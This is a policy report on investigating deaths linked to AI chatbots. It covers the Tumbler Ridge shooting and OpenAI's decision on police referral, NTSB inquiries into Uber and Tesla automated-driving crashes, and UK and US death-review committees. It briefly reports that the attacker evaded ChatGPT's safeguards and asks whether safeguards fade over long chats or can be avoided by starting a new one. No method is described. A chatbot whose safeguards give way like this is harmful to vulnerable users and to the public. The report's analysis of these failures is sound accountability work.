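The argument for a lower reporting threshold starts with the eight people who died. A police enquiry does much less harm than a school shooting, and the developer may be the only one who has seen the warning. Requiring imminent danger also excludes the earliest warnings almost by definition. A tip in June 2025, eight months before the attack, would have given the police more time to prevent it than a tip in February 2026.

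It is uncertain whether a tip to the police would have prevented the shooting. They would have received descriptions of gun violence, perhaps with no target or date, and their options would have depended on Canadian law and what they already knew about the user.

The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was, because everyone now knows which account mattered. But some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police at the time, so hindsight does not fully explain the criticism. To judge management's decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how often staff had urged a referral in other cases and what those users went on to do. The decision would be easier to understand if staff had urged referrals for hundreds of people who turned out to be harmless, and much harder to defend if this was one of only a handful of cases.

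Many users object to the monitoring itself. Futurism reported an angry reaction in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report some of them. People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe workers who read users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. The prospect of an alert may also stop people from confiding violent thoughts they would never act on, as it may with suicidal thoughts.

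A referral can also harm the person it concerns, because armed officers who arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis may frighten them and make the situation more dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge attacker seems to have been both a danger to others and in crisis herself. According to a later court ruling, she had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

A lower threshold is therefore easier to defend if the first response is mild. Police who receive an ambiguous report could check their own records and send a mental health worker with an officer, keeping an urgent armed response for explicit threats. OpenAI could help by stating how confident it is and including the surrounding conversation. It should also ask the police which referrals were useful, so that its reviewers can learn from their mistakes.

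### The inquiries and lawsuits

Several bodies are now examining the shooting, each for a different purpose.

| Who | What they opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RCMP | Criminal investigation | Continuing |
| British Columbia's chief coroner | Inquest with a jury, ordered in March | No findings appear to have been published |
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | Investigation of OpenAI | OpenAI is challenging an order to produce documents |
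| Survivors, witnesses and victims' families | Lawsuits in California | Continuing; a judge has ordered the release of most of the chat logs |
| British Columbia government | Lawsuit in California alleging negligence | Continuing, and covered by the same order |

The federal government has so far relied mainly on meetings and OpenAI's written commitments. In September, British Columbia asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

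The parties also tried mediation. Eby said OpenAI had walked away from it and blamed the company for the witnesses' lawsuits that followed (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month the province filed its own suit. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

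The privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting information. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In California, the company cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the chat logs secret. The two positions are compatible, because a company can protect a user's privacy and still dispute a regulator's powers, but both would limit what the public learns.

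### How the public learned what the chats contained

The American magazine *Mother Jones* described the conversations on 24 September, before any official inquiry had published any of them. Its journalist, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history of both accounts and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. He reported that the conversations included violent fantasies, discussions of past shootings and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT sometimes refused to go along, but the attacker reportedly evaded its safeguards. The last exchanges took place on the day of the shooting.

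Sharma said she was shocked by the article. Three days earlier, she had complained that OpenAI would not share the chats. Owen (2026) reported in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* that a second article followed on 19 November and that Sharma again called for stronger regulation.

The articles may have influenced OpenAI. It announced its limits on discussing past mass attacks five weeks after the first article, which had described conversations on that subject. But OpenAI could have been working on the limits already.

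Journalism was a poor substitute for an inquiry in other respects. Readers could not check the extracts against the full logs or work out how often ChatGPT had refused. Follman could not compel OpenAI to answer his questions, and it declined to answer any of them, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what staff had done about it. The right fix depends on those answers. If the software missed the account, OpenAI needs better detection, but if staff saw a flag and did nothing, it needs more reviewers or a different rule.

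On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December. OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep them sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed secrecy. Corley allowed narrow redactions, including advice about weapons and explosives, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about how to file those passages under seal.

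Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding may help coroners, because Google relied on the same law when it withheld Leo Barber's records. But she was deciding whether to unseal documents in a lawsuit, and another court could rule differently on a coroner's request.

The logs should help readers judge whether the first account contained explicit threats, as the province says. They are less likely to show why managers overruled the staff who wanted to call the police, which would require internal messages or testimony. Publishing them is also risky, because the attacker had talked of becoming notorious and other people may admire what they read. An inquest could examine the full record and publish only what the jury needs to explain its recommendations. It could also ask the police what they would have done with a warning.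 OpenAI's managers may be harder to question, because a British Columbia coroner's summons has no direct force in California.

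## Automated-vehicle deaths and the US crash investigator

When an automated car kills someone in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand the company's records without waiting for a lawsuit. It determines the probable cause of the crash and recommends changes, but it cannot enforce them and does not assign blame or legal liability. Uber and Tesla responded very differently to its investigations.

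### What the Uber test car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

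| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the car's system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detected an unknown object; the software predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The classification changed to a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switched several times between a vehicle and an unknown object |
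| 2.6 | 44.6 | The classification changed to a bicycle, which the software soon predicted would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification changed to an unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The classification changed to a bicycle directly in the car's path; it was too late to steer around it, and a one-second delay on braking began |
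| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended; the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement towards the car's lane. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

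Uber's design kept the car from braking hard. Engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car could brake hard only if braking at its maximum permitted rate, 7 metres per second squared, would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow only gradually. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at the maximum rate from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed to roughly 20 mph by the time it reached her. She would have been much more likely to survive an impact at that speed.

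Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

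### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's records showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time it was moving. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

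The NTSB also examined why Uber had relied on one person's attention. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it closely, which investigators call automation complacency. Uber had made this worse in autumn 2017 by reducing each car's crew from two people to one, which let the company run more cars. Supervisors could check video of the operators but rarely did, even though the few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or manager responsible only for safety.

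The NTSB therefore listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, because tests had found drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. It did not say how much each factor mattered. Arizona prosecutors were responsible for deciding criminal charges, and they charged the operator but not Uber.

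### What Uber changed before the report

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When the company resumed that December, it drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had made several changes:

- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- The software no longer waited before braking, and it would brake hard even if it could only make a collision less severe.
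- It remembered an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Each car had a second employee again, and a camera alerted a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department was independent of the teams developing and testing the cars.

The NTSB published its report in November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, but its investigators had told Uber about safety problems as they found them. Uber had also commissioned an outside review and carried out its own, so it is hard to separate the NTSB's influence from that of the two reviews. The only recommendation left for Uber was to finish introducing a safety management system, a formal way of identifying and controlling risks across the company. Uber expected this to take four to five years. It had sold its self-driving division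 by the time the NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

These changes are unusually well documented, but not all of them have been verified. Uber found in a simulation that its September 2018 software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. The NTSB reported that result without independently testing the new software.

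### Tesla's response to repeated recommendations

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck while Autopilot was on. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and find a better way to check that drivers are paying attention. Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations and continue to tell customers to stay attentive, according to Fortune (2017).

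Two more Tesla drivers died in similar circumstances. In March 2018 a car using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver was playing a game on his phone. A year later in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla hit a truck crossing its path, much as Brown's had. The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too heavily on Autopilot.

Claims Journal (2020) reported that by February 2020, more than two years after the Williston recommendations, Tesla had not formally replied to the NTSB. Recipients normally answer within 90 days, and other carmakers, including Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW, had sent replies the NTSB considered acceptable. After the Mountain View investigation, the NTSB repeated both recommendations to Tesla and changed their status to "unacceptable response", according to the trade magazine ISHN. PBS reported that in October 2021 the NTSB's chair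 wrote to Tesla again, complaining that the company was testing more advanced features on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind the three deaths.

Although Tesla had not replied, it had changed Autopilot to warn inattentive drivers more often, and drivers who ignored the warnings could lose the use of Autopilot for the rest of a trip. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can order recalls, mentioned that penalty in January 2017 when it closed its first Autopilot investigation, which had not identified a pattern of defects. But these measures did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, as the Delray Beach crash showed.

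In 2020 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA examine Autopilot for defects. NHTSA opened a new investigation the following year, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to address NHTSA's concerns. A remote software update made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from major highways, but still allowed them to use it there.

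NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed and drivers could turn off part of the fix. The recall came more than seven years after Brown's death. The NTSB may have influenced the recall by raising the problem repeatedly, but obtaining it required a regulator with legal powers.

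Uber had been testing a small fleet, had no private owners to disappoint, and needed a state's permission to continue, whereas Tesla had already sold its system to the public and could keep selling it while the NTSB waited for an answer.

### Access to evidence and public follow-up

The NTSB can inspect a wreck, subpoena records and invite organisations with useful knowledge to become parties to an investigation. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties in the Tempe case. Parties supply data and technical staff, but the NTSB writes its own analysis. A party's lawyers and insurers may not take part, and neither may anyone representing people with claims against it.

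A company's participation in an investigation helps investigators understand unfamiliar systems. For example, Uber gave them a playback of what its sensors had detected. But participation also gives the company early knowledge of the evidence and a chance to influence how investigators interpret it, while the bereaved family has no equivalent role. The NTSB can exclude a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for publishing information about the crash too early, although Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

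Federal law prevents anyone from using the NTSB's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a company has less reason to fear that cooperating will produce an official finding that can be used against it in court. Families can still use investigators' separate factual reports, which do not give a probable cause, and can seek the underlying records from the company.

The NTSB can also keep pressing an organisation after making a recommendation, which coroners in England and Wales are not permitted to do after a PFD report. In April, the NTSB (2026) sent letters that asked for replies within 90 days and warned Ford that its reply would be public. The NTSB would treat a reply that Ford marked confidential as no reply. The agency then judges the response and publishes a status for each recommendation.

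| Recommendation | Recipient | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent use of Autopilot in unsuitable conditions (2017) | Tesla | Unacceptable response, as of 2020 |
| Monitor drivers' attention more effectively (2017) | Six carmakers | Acceptable for five and unacceptable for one, as of March 2026 |
| Define and require crash data from automated systems (2017) | Transport department and NHTSA | Closed in March 2026 as unacceptable |
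| Evaluate Autopilot for defects (2020) | NHTSA | Open with an acceptable response, as of March 2026 |
| Develop and require standards for driver monitoring (2020) | NHTSA | Closed in March 2026 as acceptable and replaced by a new recommendation |

The NTSB does not name the carmaker whose response on driver monitoring was rated unacceptable, but Tesla's response had that status in 2020. An "acceptable" rating does not mean that a safety change is finished. In the last row, NHTSA received that rating for its research, although it still had not set a standard for driver monitoring.

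The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations across all forms of transport. That figure includes decades of recommendations to airlines and other organisations that are used to working with the agency, so it is a poor guide to how a technology company would respond to a recommendation to restrict a popular product.

### A dispute over what a Tesla recorded

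In April 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The lawsuit that followed became partly about whether Tesla had hidden data recorded by the car.

The plaintiffs said Tesla had hidden or lost data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having this evidence, but a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is based on the trial transcripts, gives a much harsher account. It is well established that Tesla failed to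 produce the data, but it is harder to determine whether the failure was deliberate.

In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, said that a small memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard may hold a record going back to the day of purchase. This record may be fuller than the data the car transmitted to Tesla, and it can survive even if somebody has erased that data. Its format is proprietary and difficult to read. Koopman advised anyone dealing with an important Tesla crash to make sure nobody touched the computer.

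In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and observers expected Tesla to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury divided responsibility, which the NTSB never does, but only after the plaintiffs had paid an expert to find evidence that Tesla should have been able to supply.

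### How companies learn about crashes

In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. For driver assistance, the rule applies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Companies only have to report crashes they know about, and since June 2025 they have had five days to do so after learning of one.

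Ford's experience shows how serious that limitation is. In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the second about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Ford's cars sent the company some data, but no alert when an airbag deployed.

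From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving driver assistance, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted, so it probably detected many that other companies would have missed. The figures therefore do not show that Teslas are more dangerous. Comparing the systems' safety would also require the number of miles people drove with each one, which the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to collect.

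The BlueCruise module in one of the two Fords failed to record the crash, and the other was designed to save only the two seconds before impact. Without Ford's help extracting the data, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on. The European Union requires new cars to record how their safety systems were operating before a crash. NHTSA planned to consider similar rules but dropped the plan in 2025.

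The NTSB found a fault in how Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system monitored the driver in each crash. In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen, but each brief glance at the road reset the timer for a warning. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and had probably been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position and found that Ford's camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB recommended that Ford fix both faults in new cars and prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off.

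The NTSB can also investigate incidents in which nobody died. In January 2026 it began investigating two incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis, and both investigations were still open that April, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. In Austin, a taxi passed a school bus while children were boarding. In Santa Monica, another hit a nine-year-old, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened its own investigation of the Santa Monica crash within a week, and Waymo became a party to the NTSB investigation.

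### What could work for chatbot deaths

A crash is much easier to notice than a chatbot's role in a death, because it leaves damaged vehicles at a known place and time and the police usually come. Even so, Ford took weeks to learn that its software had been involved in three deaths. A person may die hours or months after a conversation with a chatbot, and the developer receives no signal like an airbag deploying. Requiring developers to report deaths they know about would miss many cases unless families, coroners or police could also report them.

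The largest difference is in reconstructing the cause. Investigators knew where Herzberg was, how fast the car was moving and how quickly it could stop, so engineers could estimate what would have happened if the car had braked. Replaying Sophie Rottenberg's chat log could not produce a similar estimate of what she would have done if the chatbot had responded differently.

The comparison is closer for the people who were supposed to supervise the cars. They also made choices, and the NTSB could not know exactly what they were thinking. It examined how the product affected their attention and whether the company had prepared for a predictable human weakness. An investigator could ask similar questions about a chatbot, such as whether its safeguards weakened over a long conversation or whether a user could avoid them by starting a new one. The Philadelphia test is a good model because it revealed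 a fault in Ford's monitoring without requiring proof that a warning would have saved anyone.

The NTSB's way of describing causes would also suit deaths involving chatbots. The agency can name several contributing factors without dividing responsibility into percentages, so an investigator could record both a person's long illness and a chatbot's harmful replies. But the term "probable cause" could suggest more certainty than the evidence allows, especially when the chat log is incomplete.

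AI developers could take part in an investigation as parties, since outsiders would need their help to restore an old model and interpret safety flags. But after the Benavides case, an investigator should not rely on a company to say which records exist. The investigator would need the power to inspect the company's systems and preserve data before routine deletion. Barring the use of the final report in lawsuits might make employees more candid, but families should still be able to obtain the underlying evidence.

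The NTSB's public record of replies would be the easiest part to copy, and it would show which developers had ignored a warning. The NTSB also normally publishes much of the evidence from a crash, but that would be harder to justify for a chat log, which is far more private than a car's sensor data. An investigator could instead publish the faults it found, the model versions it tested and test conversations that reproduce the problem without quoting the person who died.

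## Committees that review deaths of one kind

An NTSB investigation usually explains one crash, or a few similar ones. A death-review committee looks at many deaths of one kind, so it can find out how common a problem is. In the oldest national example here, doctors have reviewed maternal deaths across England and Wales since 1952. The MBRRACE-UK programme now covers every woman in the UK and the Republic of Ireland who dies during pregnancy or within a year of its end.

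### How the UK reviews maternal deaths

The programme calls its reviews confidential enquiries, and more than 100 specialists assess the cases. MBRRACE-UK's *Maternal confidential enquiries* and its privacy notices describe the process:

1. Hospitals report each death through a secure online system, and MBRRACE-UK checks the details against routine records.
2. A small team that knows who the woman was removes her identity from the records before anyone assesses them.
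3. Specialists in pathology, obstetrics, midwifery and anaesthetics, who work at other hospitals or in other regions, compare her care with national guidelines. Psychiatrists, family doctors and others join them where relevant.
4. The assessors grade her care. They decide whether it was good, whether better care would have made no difference, or whether better care may have made a difference.
5. A group of specialists discusses all the deaths from one cause over three years and writes a chapter on what they have in common.
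6. The annual report makes recommendations to national organisations that can act on them, such as the medical royal colleges, the health service and governments.

The top grade of concern, that better care "may have made a difference", is easier to reach than a coroner's finding, because reviewers need only think a difference was possible. The grade is also vague, because it applies whether better care would have given the person a small chance of survival or a very good one. Clinicians could grade ChatGPT's replies to Sophie Rottenberg in the same way, and might agree on a grade even if they disagreed about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death.

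Anonymity has one exception. If a case suggests a serious danger that the hospital has not dealt with, assessors can flag the case, and the programme then alerts the hospital's medical director and the body that oversees such reviews.

Reviewing every death also gives a more accurate picture than relying on the deaths that coroners choose to write about. In the 29 PFD reports on maternal deaths that the King's College London researchers found, haemorrhage was the most common cause of death. But in MBRRACE-UK's full count for 2022–24, blood clots killed more than twice as many women as haemorrhage or any other direct complication of pregnancy. A health service that set its priorities from the coroners' reports could easily have put preventing haemorrhage ahead of preventing blood clots.

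The enquiries can still miss problems that aren't in the records they review. MBRRACE-UK acknowledges that its reviews of babies' deaths, which use the same method, can find only what staff wrote in the notes. They may miss a dismissive attitude or a hospital's poor working culture. Similarly, an enquiry that had a suicidal woman's medical records but not her chat log could miss what a chatbot had said to her.

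The process is also slow. Each cause of death gets a chapter once every three years, unless a worrying trend justifies an earlier review. The next chapter on suicide is due in 2028 and should cover deaths from 2024 to 2026, since the September 2026 report covered 2022 to 2024. If a woman died by suicide in January 2024, the chapter covering her death would come out more than four and a half years later.

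### Did guidance on blood clots save lives?

The best-known success linked to the enquiries is probably a fall in deaths from pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that reaches the lungs. Pregnancy makes blood clot more easily, and in 2004 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists published its first guidelines on preventing clots during pregnancy and after birth. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of a risk scoring model* reports that deaths from pulmonary embolism then fell by more than half, and that specialists credited preventive treatment.

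| Period | Deaths counted | Rate per 100,000 women giving birth |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | Pulmonary embolism | 1.56 |
| 2006–08 | Pulmonary embolism | 0.70 |
| 2009–11 | All blood clots | 1.26 |
| 2010–12 | All blood clots | 1.08 |
| 2011–13 | All blood clots | 1.01 |
| 2020–22 | All blood clots | 2.12 |

The figures for 2009 to 2013 come from *Examining the impact of introducing ICD-MM on observed trends in maternal mortality*, and the last row from *Pregnancy‐Related Venous Thromboembolism Risk Perception and Prevention in Risk‐Averse Times*.

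A little over two million women gave birth in each three-year period, which means deaths from this cause fell from roughly 33 to 16. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop in one cause of death. However, the enquiries track about ten causes, and people remember the one that improved most, so the lowest figure may have been partly luck.

Some of the improvement seems to have lasted. The rates from 2009 to 2013 are still below 1.56, even though they include clots outside the lungs, which the earlier rates leave out. The 2020–22 rate also counts more kinds of clot than the earlier rates, so it does not prove that things are now worse than before the guidelines.

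It is harder to show that the guidelines caused the fall in deaths from clots. The college issued them to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of hospitals without them for comparison. Doctors may also have become better at diagnosing and treating clots, or more alert to them because of the enquiries themselves. The guidelines appeared during the first period in the table, which is consistent with a delayed effect but also with several other explanations. The best reason to think the guidelines helped is that they recommended a treatment that prevents clots, and deaths from clots then fell.

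Deaths from clots have risen since a low point in 2017–19, even though doctors now widely assess women's risk and prescribe preventive drugs. The commentary on risk perception notes that maternal deaths overall rose in proportion, so the increase may have little to do with the guidelines. It adds that the remaining deaths are hard to prevent because only about one pregnancy in 50,000 ends in a fatal clot. If a drug halved that risk, doctors would have to treat about 100,000 women at average risk to save one life, and some of those women would suffer side effects. Doctors therefore need to identify the few women in real danger, much as an AI developer must pick out a few dangerous conversations from millions.

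### Why maternal deaths have risen overall

In 2022–24, 252 women in the UK died during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end from causes related to the pregnancy, according to MBRRACE-UK's *Maternal mortality 2022-2024* (2026). The rate was 12.80 per 100,000 women giving birth, 20 percent higher than in 2009–11. Deaths directly caused by complications of pregnancy rose by 52 percent. The government of the day had aimed to halve the maternal death rate in England by 2025.

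Covid explains little of this. Without the six deaths from Covid, the overall increase is still 17 percent, though chance could just about explain that. The rise in direct deaths is much too large to dismiss as chance.

The rise in maternal deaths shows that careful study of every death is not enough to bring deaths down. Nobody knows how many women would have died without the enquiries, so they may still have saved lives. Women aged 35 or over are about 60 percent more likely to die than those aged 25 to 29, and women in the most deprived areas are twice as likely to die as those in the least deprived. A committee of clinicians cannot change the age or poverty of pregnant women, and it does not employ midwives.

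The long-term fall in the maternal death rate is no better evidence that the enquiries helped. *Preventing Maternal Deaths* reports that the rate dropped from 66 per 100,000 in 1952–54 to 10.6 in 2009–11. But it had been falling sharply since the 1930s, before the enquiries began, thanks to antibiotics, blood transfusion and cleaner deliveries.

The Oxford unit that leads the programme published five new national recommendations in September, including faster access to antibiotics and enough operating theatres and staff for the growing number of caesarean births. The programme's leader, Marian Knight, said in NPEU's *UK maternal death rate 20% higher than in 2009–11* (2026) that the main messages had appeared consistently in earlier reports and in other investigations. When a committee has to repeat itself, lack of knowledge is probably no longer the obstacle. Recipients may disagree, lack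 money or have other priorities, and the programme has no power over any of these.

### Reviews of children's deaths

In England a panel must review the death of every child under 18. Each of the 58 panels must tell the National Child Mortality Database (NCMD) about a death within 48 hours, according to *Changes in child suicide rates and characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Every agency that knew the child then fills in a form. The professionals involved meet to draft an analysis, and the panel reviews an anonymous version, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Child death reviews* explains. The final version goes into the database.

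A local panel would struggle to spot a new danger on its own. NCMD gives a suicide rate of 1.8 per 100,000 children aged 9 to 17. England has about six million children of that age, so around 110 die by suicide each year, or about two per panel. If a chatbot had played some part in one in ten of those deaths, a typical panel would see such a case about once every five years and might think it was a one-off, while the national database would receive 11 a year.

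The database also lets researchers make comparisons that a coroner cannot. *Non-suicidal self-injury and other key predictors of suicide deaths* compared children who died by suicide between April 2019 and March 2021 with children of the same age and sex who died unexpectedly from other causes. If self-harm or bullying is much more common among the children who died by suicide, it may be a warning sign. A coroner might learn at an inquest that a child had been bullied, but would not know how many other children had been bullied.

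American child death reviews began in Los Angeles County in 1978, when health, criminal justice and social service professionals started to examine cases together, according to Palusci's *Comparing types of child fatality review in the U.S.* All 50 states now have a programme. Members typically bring their own agencies' records to meetings. Forty states have contributed more than 175,000 reviews to a shared database, and anyone has been able to explore some of the results online since late 2025, according to the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention's *Fatality Review Team News* (2025).

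Researchers have used that database to identify 153 babies who died suddenly and unexpectedly in inclined sleepers, a kind of sloping infant bed, between 2009 and 2023, according to the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention's *Fatality Review Team News* (2026). They could do this because reviewers had recorded what each baby was sleeping in. But the study appeared in 2026, four years after Congress banned the sale of these products.

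### Domestic violence and overdose reviews

Domestic homicide reviews in England and Wales examine killings by a partner, former partner or relative. An independent chair leads a panel that usually includes the police, the council, health services and a domestic abuse charity. Unlike the maternal enquiries, these reviews normally result in a published account of each case, with names changed. Readers can therefore judge the reasoning, although neighbours and relatives may recognise the people involved.

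Australia has pooled such reviews nationally since 2011. Its network draws on coroners' files, police reports, judges' sentencing remarks and press coverage, according to the *NMRF Literature review* by New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission. An inquiry into the deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg could use the same mix of sources, since Soelberg had published part of his chat history.

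American overdose reviews are mostly local. Public health staff, treatment providers, police and medical examiners reconstruct a person's last months and look for moments when somebody could have helped. Federal rules give addiction-treatment records extra protection, so a team may need consent from the person's representative to see some of the most useful evidence. In Florida, *SB 1752* (DiCeglie, 2026) proposed separate state committees for overdoses and suicides, supported by local ones. A suicide committee would be especially relevant to chatbots because it could cover adults, whom child death reviews leave out.

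| Committee | Who takes part | Records | What the public sees | Who receives recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK maternal enquiries | Clinicians from other hospitals or regions | Medical records, under special permission | National figures and anonymous lessons | Royal colleges, health services, governments |
| English child death panels | Local health, police, education and social care professionals | Information from every agency that knew the child, by law | National figures and reports on themes | Local services and national bodies |
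| US child death reviews | Health, police and social service professionals | Members' own files, within limits set by state law | Totals and online charts | Local, state and national bodies |
| Domestic homicide reviews, England and Wales | Independent chair, public services and charities | Each agency's account of its contact with the family | Usually a full report with names changed | The agencies involved and central government |
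| US overdose reviews | Public health, treatment, police and medical examiners | Depends on state law and consent | Usually anonymous summaries | Local and state bodies |

All these committees were designed with public services in mind. Legal permission to use a patient's medical records does not extend to conversations stored by OpenAI in the United States. The law on English child death reviews requires panels to gather information from every agency that had contact with the child, but NCMD's *Child Death Review Data Release* lists health, social care, police and education services as examples, so a developer could reasonably argue that it is not an agency.

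Lawmakers can give a review committee access to more records if they see a need. In 2026, for example, Kentucky did this for its panel on deaths and near-deaths from suspected child abuse, according to the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee.

### Do these committees prevent deaths?

No controlled study appears to have shown that any of these committees reduces deaths. The closest is the EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *Improving the injury prevention capacity of child fatality review teams* (2004), a Washington State project that gave some child death review teams extra support and compared them with other teams.

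| Measure | Supported teams | Comparison teams |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention-related information that the teams filled in | 73% before, 88% after | 77% before, 56% after |
| Quality score for written recommendations | 4.3 before, 7.6 after | 4.0 before, 3.7 after |

The supported teams got better at identifying measures backed by evidence and at writing clear recommendations, which is useful because vague recommendations are easy to ignore. But the published results do not show whether anybody followed the better recommendations or whether fewer children died. Because the project supported existing teams, it also could not establish whether having a team is better than having none.

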